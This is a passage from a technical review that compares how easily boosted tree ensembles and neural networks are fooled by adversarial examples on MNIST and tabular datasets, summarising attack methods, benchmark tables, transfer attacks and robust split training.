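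It can still stop too early if the only improvement requires changing several trees at once. The paper therefore compares it with the exact solver of Kantchelian and colleagues, HopSkipJump, and the Cube attack. Andriushchenko and Hein designed Cube for boosted trees under L∞. It resembles Square Attack but changes random features instead of squares. On many of their models, Cube's error rate equalled the certified bound, so no attack could have done better. But Cube either leaves a feature unchanged or moves it to a limit of the budget, so it can miss adversarial examples in between.

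This table shows how many times larger each attack's average distance was than the exact average, for ordinary boosted trees:

| Dataset | HopSkipJump, L∞ | Cube, L∞ | Leaf-based, L∞ | HopSkipJump, L2 | Leaf-based, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Diabetes | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| ijcnn | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| MNIST, 2s and 6s | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 13.4 | 1.3 |
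| MNIST, all digits | 8.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 33.7 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 11.9 | 1.5 |

The L∞ ratios in the last two rows are approximate because the exact averages cover only 50 images. The leaf-based attack is close to exact on the three tabular datasets, but on the larger image tasks the L∞ distances it finds are about twice the exact ones. On random forests, its average distances were at most 17% above the exact averages for L∞ and at most 7% above them for L2.

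It is also much faster than the exact solver. For all ten MNIST digits, it took 0.24 seconds per image under either distance, while the solver took 375 seconds under L∞ and 33 seconds under L2. On HIGGS under L∞, it took 0.036 seconds and the solver took 52 minutes, and their average distances were equal to three decimal places.

An attack's error can differ between models, which distorts comparisons even between two tree ensembles. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* also tested MNIST models trained for robustness. With the exact solver, the average L∞ distance was about 19 times as large after robust training, at 0.270 instead of 0.014. The increase was 10-fold with the leaf-based attack, 5-fold with Cube and 3-fold with HopSkipJump. The weaker attacks made robust training look less beneficial because they overestimated the ordinary model's robustness by a larger factor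 than the robustly trained model's.

### What a fair comparison needs

An exact attack, run until it finishes, is the best choice for trees. If that takes too long, the leaf-based attack gives an upper bound on the minimal distance and a certificate gives a lower bound. For the ordinary MNIST model, these bounds average 0.029 and 0.011 under L∞. They are further apart under L2, at 0.072 and 0.013, so a comparison that depends on where the minimal distance falls between them needs the exact attack.

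An attack on a neural network has to suit that network. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it stopped improving, which took between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps. If part of a network had no useful gradient, they used a smooth approximation of that part to calculate the gradient, but still used the original network to make predictions. If a network made random choices, they averaged the gradient over many of them. An attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square Attack, helps catch failures of the gradient attacks. Counting the network as fooled on an input if any of the attacks succeeds gives the lowest, and therefore most accurate, estimate of robustness.

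Using the same attack on both models isn't enough to compare their robustness. HopSkipJump found an average L2 distance of 1.45 for the boosted trees on MNIST, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report a median of 1.48 for a network on the same dataset after 20,000 queries. These distances make the two models look almost equally robust, but the exact average for the trees is 0.043. For a different MNIST network, Cheng and colleagues found an average of 0.99 with the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack, so HopSkipJump's error may be much larger for trees than for networks.

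Both models also need the same test inputs, distance measure, feature scaling and perturbation budgets. If a column can hold only certain values, both attacks have to respect that. Either both sets of results should include mistakes made without an attack, or both should be limited to inputs that the two models classify correctly.

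## Which model is easier to fool on images after ordinary training?

Few studies have attacked trees and neural networks on the same images. The first systematic comparison is the digit experiment by Kantchelian and colleagues. They trained seven models in the ordinary way to tell 2s from 6s in MNIST, using 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images:

- boosted trees (1,000 trees, each up to four splits deep)
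- a random forest
- a neural network with three hidden layers of tanh neurons, whose output levels off for large inputs
- a convex polytope machine, which takes the maximum of several linear functions for each class and compares the two
- a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which scores an image by its similarity to stored training images
- two linear models with different penalties on their weights

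The boosted trees and the network were equally accurate, each with a test error of 0.25%, or about five images.

They then took 100 test images that all seven models classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would fool each model under L0, L1, L2 and L∞. The two tree ensembles were the easiest to fool under all four distances. The kernel model appeared hardest to fool. The network and the convex polytope machine were in between, with similar results.

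The distances appear as box plots, but the 2015 preprint gives a few numbers for L0. Changing 8 of the 784 pixels was enough to fool the boosted trees on the median image, compared with about 15 for the convex polytope machine. A boosted model of the same size gives a rough idea of the other distances, with exact averages of 0.065 under L∞ and 0.183 under L2. An L2 distance of 0.183 is equivalent to changing one pixel by about 18% of its range.

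### How much of the gap could come from the attacks?

The distances for the trees are exact, but Kantchelian and colleagues used projected gradient descent on the network, so its distances may be too large. This is a particular concern with tanh neurons because their slope is close to zero where their output levels off, so the gradient may give little information about which way to change the image. They also attacked the kernel model with gradients, so its first place may partly reflect a weak attack.

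The convex polytope machine avoids this problem. Its score is

$$F(x) = \max_{i}\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i) \;-\; \max_{j}\,(v_j \cdot x + c_j),$$

where each maximum is over 30 linear functions of the pixels. This is equivalent to a shallow neural network with two "maxout" neurons, one per class. Because it consists of linear pieces, a mixed-integer solver can find its nearest adversarial example too. The trees did worse in this comparison as well, although both sides had exact distances. Weak attacks therefore can't explain the whole result, at least for this small network. They could still explain part of the tanh network's lead.

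Unlike the published version, the preprint has no random forest, uses a smaller network (hidden layers of 40, 30 and 20 neurons), and includes no L0 attack on the network. Under L2, the solver hit its one-hour limit on every image for both the boosted trees and the convex polytope machine, so those distances are upper bounds. The boosted trees still came last, but letting the searches finish could change how they rank against the convex polytope machine.

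### Using the same attack on both models

Using the same best-effort attack on both models avoids mixing exact and best-effort attacks. Cheng and colleagues did this on all ten MNIST digits under L2, using their own attack, which needs only the predicted class. At each step, the attack measures how 20 small random changes of direction affect the distance to the decision boundary, then adjusts its direction to shorten that distance.

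The boosted trees had an accuracy of 98.1% and the network, which had four convolutional layers, had 99.5%. The attack found these average distances:

| Model | Queries per image | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 5,125 | 0.611 |
| | 11,858 | 0.558 |
| | 32,230 | 0.551 |
| Network | 22,940 | 1.188 |
| | 51,683 | 1.049 |
| | 126,486 | 1.011 |

The trees measure about half as robust as the network, and the real gap is probably larger because this attack, like HopSkipJump, probably works much better on the network. Its final average on the network is within 2% of the 0.992 that the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack found. Cheng and colleagues had no similar check for the trees. Sign-OPT, a later version of their attack, overestimated the robustness of another boosted-tree model of the same digits by a factor of 28, averaging 1.20 when the exact average is 0.043.

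The distance for the trees in the table barely falls after 11,858 queries, but the attack may have got stuck before it came close to the minimum. The nearest adversarial example for a tree ensemble can differ from the original image in very few pixels, while a random direction changes all of them. If only ten pixels matter, changing each of them by 0.014 gives an L2 distance of 0.044, but changing all 784 by that amount gives 0.39. To find the smaller change, the attack has to remove hundreds of changes that have no effect on the prediction. This is less of a problem for a network whose score depends a little on every pixel.

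*BOSH* (2019) tested MNIST models again with an attack that searches from many starting points and drops the less promising ones. This stronger attack reduced the average L2 distance for boosted trees to 0.722, from 0.952 with the older attack. Its average for the network was 0.91, so the trees again look easier to fool, but by a smaller margin. Both tree distances are above the 0.551 that Cheng and colleagues had already reached, so the models, images or attack settings presumably differed. These figures are a poor guide to the real size of the gap, since even the stronger attack may find distances well above the true minimum for trees.

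A better estimate uses the most suitable attack for each model, even though the results come from separate studies. For all ten MNIST digits after ordinary training, they are:

| Distance | Boosted trees, exact average | Network, best-effort distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.043 | 0.99 (average, Carlini–Wagner) | 23 |
| L∞ | 0.014 | 0.136 (median, HopSkipJump) | 10 |

The two rows use different networks, and the exact L∞ average covers only 50 images, so the ratios are rough. The L2 ratio is higher, as expected if trees depend on fewer pixels than networks do. The difference could also come from the attacks or from the choice of average or median.

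Both ratios are probably too high, because the attacks on the network may not have found the smallest perturbations that fool it. But the two models would be equally robust under L2 only if the Carlini–Wagner distance were 23 times too large, which seems unlikely for an attack that uses the network's gradients and was tuned separately for each image. Proving that the network is more robust would require a certified lower bound on the distance needed to fool it.

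### Adversarial images made for other models

An attacker can also compute adversarial images on one model and try them on another. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did this with five kinds of model trained on MNIST: a convolutional network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a single decision tree. They used the fast gradient sign method, at an L∞ budget of 0.25, to make the images for three of the five.

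The decision tree was the easiest to fool. It misclassified between 47% and 89% of the adversarial images, depending on which model was used to generate them, including 87% of those generated using logistic regression. The network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying between 0.8% and 38%.

This fits the other results, but it is weak evidence about boosted trees. A single tree has no other trees to correct its errors, and it is usually much less accurate on digits than a boosted ensemble. Papernot and colleagues also matched the average L1 size of the changes for only four of the models, at about 11.5%. They couldn't match it for the attack on the decision tree, where the changes averaged only 1.05%, so images from the tree were an easier test for the other models.

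The network's low rates also don't mean it can withstand L∞ changes of this size. In another experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained five networks on separate sets of 10,000 digits and attacked each with a budget of 0.3. At least 49% of the adversarial images made for one network also fooled another. The network's rates may have been low because the changes computed on other kinds of model were in the wrong direction for it.

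The direction of a change to an image may matter less for trees. In the ordinary boosted model that Andriushchenko and Hein examined, most thresholds were very close to 0 or 1, as are most pixel values. If the single tree was similar, changing many pixels by 0.25 would cross many of its thresholds, even if the attacker designed the change for a different model.

### Training against L0 attacks made other attacks easier

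Kantchelian and colleagues also tried to make their boosted trees harder to fool by training them on adversarial examples. The exact solver was too slow to produce enough of these, so they built a faster attack that changes one pixel at a time:

1. For each pixel, calculate how the score would change if the pixel went up or down by a fixed amount. The attack tries amounts from 1/256 of the brightness range to the whole range.
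2. Make the change that moves the score furthest towards the wrong class.
3. Repeat until the attack has used up its budget of pixels.

This attack can cross distant thresholds, unlike ZOO, whose steps are tiny. It is fast because changing one pixel affects a tree only if the tree tests that pixel on the path the image currently takes. With 1,000 trees up to four splits deep, there are at most 4,000 such tests, whereas recalculating every tree for every pixel would take 784,000 tree evaluations. The attack found good adversarial examples in under a second, though it can miss changes that work only in combination.

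In the preprint, Kantchelian and colleagues attacked all 11,876 training images, changing at most 10 pixels in each, added the results to the training data with the correct labels, and retrained the model. They did this 60 times, which added more than 700,000 images. The first few rounds made the model easier to fool, but by the end an attacker had to change 30 pixels in the median image, up from 8. The retrained models also tended to make fewer mistakes on ordinary test images. In the published version, they added new adversarial examples at every boosting round instead of retraining the whole model each time.

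In both versions, the hardened model was easier to fool than the original under L1, L2 and L∞. This is possible because an L0 attacker may change a pixel by any amount. Training against such an attacker rewards a model for relying on more pixels, but not for keeping its thresholds away from the data. An invented example shows how L0 robustness can rise while the other three distances fall:

| | Original model | Hardened model |
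|---|---|---|
| Pixels the attacker has to change | 8 | 30 |
| Change needed in each pixel | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| L0 distance | 8 | 30 |
| L1 distance | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| L2 distance | 0.14 | 0.055 |
| L∞ distance | 0.05 | 0.01 |

To fool the hardened model, the attacker has to change nearly four times as many pixels, but each change is only a fifth as large. We can't tell whether this happened in the real model without knowing its final thresholds.

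### Would the result hold for other images?

Telling 2s from 6s is easy, and a result on 100 such images may not apply to harder tasks. The estimates for all ten digits agree with this result, but they also come from MNIST, where most pixels are black or white. A network can ignore small changes to such pixels without losing much useful information. In photographs, small differences in brightness and colour can matter more.

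Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence that networks are more fragile on photographs than on handwritten digits. Using the same network design for both datasets, they found that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average L2 distance of 0.99 on MNIST but only 0.10 on CIFAR-10, although the photographs have about four times as many features. The CIFAR-10 figure is much closer to the exact averages for boosted trees, which are 0.043 on MNIST and 0.049 on Fashion-MNIST. Because the tasks differ, these figures don't establish which model would be more robust on photographs, but they suggest that the large gap between networks and trees on MNIST may not carry over to other images.

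No one appears to have repeated Kantchelian and colleagues' comparison with a modern network, current attacks on that network and an exact attack on the trees. This may be because people rarely use boosted trees to classify raw photographs. A replication could start with Fashion-MNIST, since exact distances for boosted trees are already available and its images contain more shades of grey than handwritten digits.

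## Which model is easier to fool on tabular data after ordinary training?

People use boosted trees mostly on tabular data, so a comparison there matters more than one on handwritten digits. It is also harder, because some changes to a row are impossible. A loan applicant can't edit the fields that the lender fills in, and a web address can't be shorter than its host name. The few studies that attack boosted trees and neural networks on the same tables differ in how they treat these limits, which distance they use, and how strong their attacks are.

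### Which changes to a row are possible?

Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, sort the limits on an attacker into four types:

- **Mutability:** some features are out of the attacker's reach.
- **Boundaries:** each feature has a lowest and a highest possible value.
- **Types:** a feature may have to be a whole number or one of a few categories.
- **Relations:** some features depend on others. In credit data, the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts.

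Each limit removes some of the attacker's options, so it can only increase a model's minimal adversarial distance or leave it unchanged. How much the distance increases depends on which features the model uses. In the earlier example, the linear model has 100 weights of 0.1 and a margin of 1, and the stump's threshold is 0.3 away. If 40 of the 100 features become immutable, the linear model's L∞ distance rises from 0.1 to 0.17 and its L2 distance from 1.0 to 1.3. The stump's distance stays at 0.3 if the attacker can still change the feature it uses, but if that feature is immutable, no change can fool the stump. A model that depends on few features may therefore gain a lot of robustness from a limit on one dataset and none on another.

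Categorical and linked features also affect the two distances differently. When several 0–1 columns encode a category, switching to another category changes two of them, which gives an L∞ distance of 1 and an L2 distance of 1.41. A budget of 0.5 therefore rules out the switch under either measure. If raising one feature by 0.1 forces a second to rise by 0.1, the L∞ distance is still 0.1 but the L2 distance grows to 0.14.

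### An attack that respects the limits

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, combine a gradient attack with a search that needs no gradients. The combination is known as CAA. Its gradient half, CAPGD, changes the row $x$ step by step to increase

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss for the true class $y$. Each penalty is zero if the row respects a limit and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. For the rule that open accounts can't exceed total accounts, the penalty is max(0, open − total), so a row with 12 open accounts out of 10 has a penalty of 2. CAPGD halves its step size when progress stalls. It also recalculates any feature that a formula determines from the others.

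CAPGD can't attack a tree ensemble because the loss is constant inside every box, so its gradient there is zero. Only the penalties would have a nonzero gradient, and they depend on whether the row is valid, not on the model's prediction.

The search half, MOEVA, is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a collection of altered rows, combines and mutates them to create new ones, and selects the best for the next round. A row ranks higher if the model gives the true class a low probability, the change is small, and the row breaks few limits. MOEVA uses only the model's output, so it works on trees as well as networks.

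CAA runs CAPGD on every input, then runs MOEVA on those where CAPGD failed. When these two attacks and a third were tested on five networks and four datasets, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 inputs and only MOEVA succeeded on 953. CAA attacks tree ensembles with MOEVA alone, so it is a weaker test for trees than for networks.

An attack that ignores the limits can give a badly misleading ranking. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, attacked networks that detect phishing addresses, both with and without knowledge of the limits. If an altered row broke a limit, they counted the attack as a failure. The table gives the share of phishing addresses that each network still detected:

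| Network | No attack | Attack ignores limits | Attack respects limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| VIME | 92.5% | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 29.9% | 11.0% |
| RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% |

RLN and TabTransformer look like the most robust networks under the first attack but are the least robust under the second. The first attack mostly produced invalid rows against them, so its results understated how easily valid changes could fool them.

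### Nine models on credit, phishing and intensive-care data

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) uses CAA to compare XGBoost, a random forest, the same five networks and two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Of the five networks, TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, RLN learns how strongly to penalise each weight, STG learns which features to ignore, and VIME pretrains by reconstructing corrupted rows.

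Djilani and colleagues attacked only one class in each of the three datasets: loans that the lender should refuse, phishing web addresses, and intensive-care patients who died. Robust accuracy here is the share of that class that the model still identifies correctly after the attack.

Djilani and colleagues used a budget of 0.5. They don't name the distance measure, but it is almost certainly L2, because the original CAA experiments used L2 with the same budget and the two sets of results for the five networks differ by at most 2.4 percentage points.

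Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, followed by robust accuracy under CAA:

| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3% | 97.4 → 16.3% | 80.4 → 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5% | 95.9 → 48.3% | 49.3 → 11.0% |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6% | 93.3 → 56.9% | 77.6 → 63.6% |
| VIME | 67.1 → 2.8% | 92.5 → 47.1% | 72.3 → 50.3% |
| RLN | 68.1 → 0.0% | 94.4 → 10.6% | 77.5 → 60.9% |
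| TabTransformer | 70.2 → 5.6% | 93.6 → 8.3% | 75.5 → 46.0% |
| TabNet | 67.5 → 0.3% | 93.4 → 9.1% | 79.7 → 5.5% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0% | 97.1 → 25.2% | 70.7 → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2% | 96.7 → 20.2% | 75.5 → 30.5% |

(For TabPFNv2 on the credit data, the text of the paper gives 8.5% instead of 9.0%.)

XGBoost ranks third in robust accuracy on the credit data, sixth on the phishing data and fifth on the intensive-care data. Some networks rank above it and others below. STG ranks first on all three datasets, while RLN ranks last on credit but second on intensive care. The foundation models are close to XGBoost on credit, slightly better on phishing and slightly worse on intensive care.

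Ordinary performance is a poor guide to these differences. *TabularBench* reports how well XGBoost and the five networks separate the two classes without an attack, using the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect. On these three datasets, XGBoost scores highest, but every network is within about 0.02 of it.

Attacking only one class also affects the results. A model that labelled every address as phishing would have a robust accuracy of 100% but would be useless. More realistically, a model that predicts the attacked class more readily starts with a higher accuracy on that class, and an attacker may have to lower its score further. The random forest's robust accuracy of 11.0% is partly explained by its low accuracy before the attack, when it identified only 49.3% of the patients who died. But CAA also flipped 78% of the forest's correct predictions, compared with 56% of XGBoost's.

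### How much does the missing gradient attack help the trees?

The original CAA paper also reports what happens when MOEVA attacks the five networks alone. This allows a comparison in which every model faces the same search, with the same number of rounds. The robust accuracies are:

| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 10.3% | 16.3% | 35.7% |
| STG | 55.4% | 58.2% | 68.8% |
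| VIME | 24.1% | 56.5% | 59.4% |
| RLN | 0.8% | 23.6% | 67.7% |
| TabTransformer | 10.7% | 18.2% | 59.2% |
| TabNet | 0.8% | 17.5% | 13.9% |

Without the gradient attack, XGBoost has lower robust accuracy than the network in 12 of the 15 comparisons, although two of the 12 are nearly ties. Under the full attack, it was lower in only seven. Much of XGBoost's apparent advantage over some networks therefore comes from the gradient attack, which lowers the networks' robust accuracy and can't be run on trees.

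This doesn't prove that XGBoost is easier to fool than most of the networks. The full attack gives more accurate figures for the networks, and MOEVA may find a larger share of the adversarial examples for trees than for networks, though MOEVA is unlikely to find all of those for trees. When Djilani and colleagues varied the number of search rounds, the results changed mainly on the phishing data and for the two tree ensembles, so a longer search would probably lower the ensembles' robust accuracy further.

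A network can also look robust because the search is too short. On a fourth dataset, which has ordinary and botnet traffic and 360 constraints, CAPGD never fooled any of the five networks. RLN's robust accuracy was 94.0% after 100 rounds of MOEVA, but Simonetto and colleagues report that it fell below 40% with 200 rounds and to zero with 1,000. STG and TabTransformer remained robust even after 1,000 rounds.

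For the foundation models, Djilani and colleagues varied both the budget and the length of the search. On the phishing data, doubling the L2 budget from 0.5 to 1 made little difference, but increasing the search from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved the models' robust accuracy. The figures reported for that data therefore depend more on the length of the search than on the L2 budget, so they are a poor guide to the distance to the nearest adversarial example. On the credit data, neither a larger budget nor a longer search helped the attack much. The remaining loans may be hard to flip with the permitted changes, or both halves of the attack may fail on them for some other reason.

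TabICL also resisted CAPGD much better than it resisted MOEVA on the phishing data. CAPGD alone left it with 82.9% accuracy, while the full attack left it with 20.2%. This matches one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of gradient masking. A study that used only CAPGD would have made TabICL look far more robust than XGBoost.

### Altered rows made for other models

Djilani and colleagues also tested the altered rows made for each model on all the other models. These transfer attacks stay within the same limits and budget.

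On the credit data, attacking the random forest directly with MOEVA greatly overestimates its robustness. Its robust accuracy under that attack is 27.5%, the second-highest of the nine models, but its accuracy is only 6.5% on rows made to fool VIME and 7.8% on rows made to fool RLN. The direct search missed many adversarial examples that a gradient attack on a different model found. If each model is scored by its lowest accuracy under any attack, the forest drops to fifth place, below XGBoost and both foundation models.

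XGBoost's credit figure is more consistent, at 10.2% on rows made to attack VIME and 10.3% under direct attack. On the other two datasets, no transfer attack was nearly as effective against XGBoost as the direct attack. The strongest transfer attacks left it with 46.6% on phishing and 56.7% on intensive care.

The next table compares how attacks transfer in both directions. Each cell gives two losses of accuracy, in percentage points. The first is XGBoost's loss on rows made to fool the listed model, and the second is the listed model's loss on rows made to fool XGBoost.

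| Other model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 9.4 / 2.2 | 20.0 / 4.0 | 7.2 / 0.8 |
| VIME | 57.7 / 16.4 | 24.5 / 4.0 | 13.9 / 2.2 |
| RLN | 56.1 / 37.8 | 40.4 / 15.2 | 9.7 / 1.1 |
| TabTransformer | 38.8 / 19.1 | 50.8 / 17.7 | 19.6 / 2.5 |
| TabNet | 43.7 / 30.5 | 19.5 / 20.6 | 13.0 / 25.0 |
| TabPFNv2 | 35.2 / 30.8 | 44.3 / 34.5 | 23.1 / 20.1 |
| TabICL | 31.1 / 29.9 | 36.1 / 33.2 | 23.7 / 16.7 |

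XGBoost loses more in 19 of the 21 pairs. This may be because XGBoost is easier to fool, or because rows made for XGBoost transfer less well to networks. Those rows all come from MOEVA, which favors small changes, whereas CAPGD does not favor changes well inside the budget. A change that moves a feature just past one of XGBoost's thresholds may be too small to affect a network. Testing these explanations would require comparing rows that MOEVA alone made for both models, with changes of the same size.

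The foundation models are much more vulnerable than most of the networks to adversarial rows crafted against XGBoost, which may mean that their decision boundaries are more like XGBoost's. TabICL's synthetic pretraining data come partly from tree-based models, which could contribute to the similarity, but TabPFNv2 is vulnerable in much the same way.

Transfer attacks work better the more closely the substitute model resembles the target. Djilani and colleagues attacked one copy of TabPFNv2 with rows made for another copy. On the credit data, the target's accuracy was 9.2% when both copies used the same labelled examples, 32.6% when the substitute had different examples from the same source, and 46.0% when it had only a tenth of the target's examples. The target was equally fragile in all three tests, so the differences come entirely from what the attacker knew.

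### L∞ attacks through an imitation network

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) used a substitute model to attack XGBoost, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL under L∞. The models had to distinguish malicious from harmless network traffic in two datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, which covers household devices infected by botnets. Each model got 2,000 labelled rows and classified 1,000 test rows, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times.

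For each of the three models, they trained a small neural network to imitate its class probabilities. They then ran 50 steps of a gradient attack on the imitation and gave the altered rows to the real model. XGBoost's score has no useful gradient, but the imitation's does, so the same procedure works for all three models.

The attack can work without finding XGBoost's exact thresholds. In the ten-stump example, an imitation network would learn to associate high values with one class and low values with the other. An attacker following its gradient would then raise every feature, which flips the prediction if the budget is at least 0.02. The attack is more likely to fail where the real score rises and falls over a short distance, because a smooth imitation may miss those changes.

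The imitations agreed with the target models on about 98–99% of unaltered rows, but two models can agree on real data and still have different boundaries between the data points. An altered row may fool the imitation and not the target, even though a different change within the budget would fool the target. The attack's success rate is therefore only a lower bound on the share of rows that an attacker can flip. Treating a failed transfer as evidence of robustness would repeat the mistake of trusting the ZOO attack on XGBoost in the experiments by Rajhans and Khawarev.

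As a control, Nassiri and colleagues changed each feature by a random amount between −ε and ε. They report the gap between the attack's success rate and that of the noise, counting only rows that the model had classified correctly. The budget ε is in standard deviations. These are the largest gaps for each model:

| Model | CIC-IDS2017 | N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.385 at ε = 0.30 | 0.520 at ε = 0.10 |
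| TabPFN-2.5 | 0.380 at ε = 0.20 | 0.543 at ε = 0.30 |
| TabICL | 0.351 at ε = 0.05 | 0.514 at ε = 0.50 |

The noise control shows whether the attack does more than a random disturbance would. For XGBoost on N-BaIoT at ε = 0.50, the attack flipped the predictions for 64.7% of the rows and noise flipped 26.1%, a gap of 38.6 percentage points, so most of these failures required more than random noise.

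The total success rate is a better measure of robustness than the gap, because rows that noise can flip are real failures within the budget. The gap measures how much the attack's chosen direction matters, so its size alone doesn't show whether a model is fragile or robust. On CIC-IDS2017 at ε = 0.50, TabICL's gap was only 0.006 because noise fooled it almost as often as the attack did.

Even for that purpose, the comparison isn't quite fair. The noise and the attack have the same L∞ limit, but uniform noise changes most features by less than that limit. With N-BaIoT's 114 features and ε = 0.10, the noise has a typical L2 length of about 0.62, while changing every feature by the full ε gives a length of 1.07. Part of the gap may therefore come from the attack's larger changes. Randomly changing each feature by exactly +ε or −ε would be a stricter control.

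Since the success rate can't be lower than the gap, an attacker can flip at least 52% of XGBoost's correct predictions on N-BaIoT by changing each feature by up to 0.10 standard deviations. The median minimal L∞ distance on those rows is therefore at most about 0.10 for XGBoost and, by the same reasoning, 0.30 for TabPFN-2.5 and 0.50 for TabICL. These upper bounds don't establish which model is the most robust, because TabPFN-2.5 could have a true median of 0.05.

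Nassiri and colleagues let the attack change every feature and didn't enforce any relations between features, so some altered rows may describe traffic that can't exist. Adding such limits would allow fewer changes and might make all three models harder to fool. They also removed seven features from CIC-IDS2017 and one from N-BaIoT that could each separate the classes with more than 97% accuracy using a single threshold. Boosted trees can easily rely on such a feature, so XGBoost might be either more or less robust on the original data, depending on how close the rows are to the feature's threshold.

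### Other evidence from insurance, fraud and general tabular data

In *Security evaluation of Deep Neural Networks and Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, Kühlem, Mauthe and colleagues (2024) trained two boosted-tree models and two deep networks to predict insurance claims and detect fraud. They used an attack that targets the most important features and requires little knowledge of the model. It could be very successful against both kinds, and changing one or a few features could have a strong effect. Their published summary gives no success rates or distances, so it is evidence that both kinds are vulnerable but not that either is more so.

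A broader comparison favours TabICL over XGBoost, but most of it concerns a different kind of robustness. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested the two on 24 datasets under eight kinds of manipulation. TabICL was more accurate under seven of them and tied with XGBoost under the eighth, where both fell to 78.7%. TabICL lost more accuracy in that case because it started higher, at 88.8% against 86.2% on unmodified data. As Nassiri and colleagues note, some of the manipulations corrupt the labelled examples instead of the row to be classified, so those results don't measure the smallest change to a row that flips a prediction.

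For fraud and credit, the attacker's costs may matter more than distance. In the invented fraud detector, lowering a €500 payment to just under €490 costs the fraudster a little over €10, while waiting two months may make the fraud impossible. Neither L∞ nor L2 reflects this difference. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso proposed weighing the cost of each change against what the attacker gains. Simonetto and colleagues tested a related search attack, BF*, on their networks under the usual L2 budget. BF* beat CAA only against STG on the credit data, where it lowered robust accuracy to 53.0%, compared with 53.6% for CAA. The test didn't include trees or measure the attacker's profit, so it can't show which model would be cheaper to evade.

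No published study appears to have attacked boosted trees and networks on the same tabular data under both L∞ and L2. Djilani and colleagues used L2 and Nassiri and colleagues used L∞, but their datasets, attacks and limits also differ. The prediction that trees do worse relative to networks under L2 than under L∞ is therefore untested on tabular data.

### Does any ranking hold across datasets?

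The most consistent result is that STG is harder to fool than XGBoost under the L2 budget of 0.5. Its robust accuracy is at least 27 percentage points higher on all three datasets, and the transfer attacks don't reduce this lead. But STG's figures come from best-effort attacks, so they don't prove that it is more robust.

Neither boosted trees nor neural networks are consistently easier to fool. VIME, TabTransformer and RLN are each less robust than XGBoost on one or two datasets and more robust on the others. TabNet has lower robust accuracy than XGBoost on all three datasets, but XGBoost faced a weaker attack, and under MOEVA alone TabNet was slightly ahead on phishing. The ranking of the foundation models relative to XGBoost also varies, and a longer search could reverse the differences.

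The comparison on tabular data is less clear than in the digit experiments, where boosted trees were much easier to fool than the networks. An exact attack on XGBoost could help clarify it. The mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues can include linear constraints, and all the relations that Simonetto and colleagues define for the intensive-care data are linear. Solving it for XGBoost would show how many adversarial examples MOEVA misses on that data, and whether XGBoost's true robust accuracy is closer to 35.7% or to TabNet's 5.5%.

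## How do the two compare after training for robustness?

Ordinary boosting has no reason to keep its thresholds away from the training data. Robust training provides one by minimising the loss at the worst input within a budget ε of each training example:

$$\min_F \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(y_i F(x_i + \delta)\big).$$

The same objective works for networks. Training can approximate the inner maximum with a gradient attack, or compute an upper bound on it with bound propagation, and then update the network's weights to reduce the result. A boosted model grows one split at a time, so training has to account for the worst case when choosing each split.

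### Scoring a split by its worst case

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, changed the way XGBoost chooses splits. XGBoost normally scores a split by how much it would reduce the loss. For any group of training examples, let $G$ be the sum of their slopes $g_i$, let $H$ be the sum of their curvatures $h_i$, and let $Q = G^2/(H + \lambda)$. The score of a split is then

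$$S = \frac{Q_{\text{left}} + Q_{\text{right}} - Q_{\text{node}}}{2} - \gamma,$$

where "node" refers to all the examples before the split, and γ is a penalty for adding a leaf. In the robust version, an attacker can push any example within ε of the threshold to the other side. The split's score is the lowest $S$ the attacker can cause.

Finding that minimum exactly could mean checking all $2^n$ ways to distribute the $n$ examples near the threshold. Chen and colleagues check only four. An invented split shows how these work. It perfectly separates four legitimate payments from four fraudulent ones, and two payments on each side are within ε of the threshold. Each legitimate payment has $g = 0.5$, each fraudulent one has $g = -0.5$, and all have $h = 0.25$, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.

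| Arrangement | Left side | Right side | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 4 legitimate | 4 fraudulent | 2.00 |
| All four nearby payments go right | 2 legitimate | 2 legitimate, 4 fraudulent | 0.53 |
| All four go left | 4 legitimate, 2 fraudulent | 2 fraudulent | 0.53 |
| The nearby payments swap sides | 2 of each | 2 of each | 0 |

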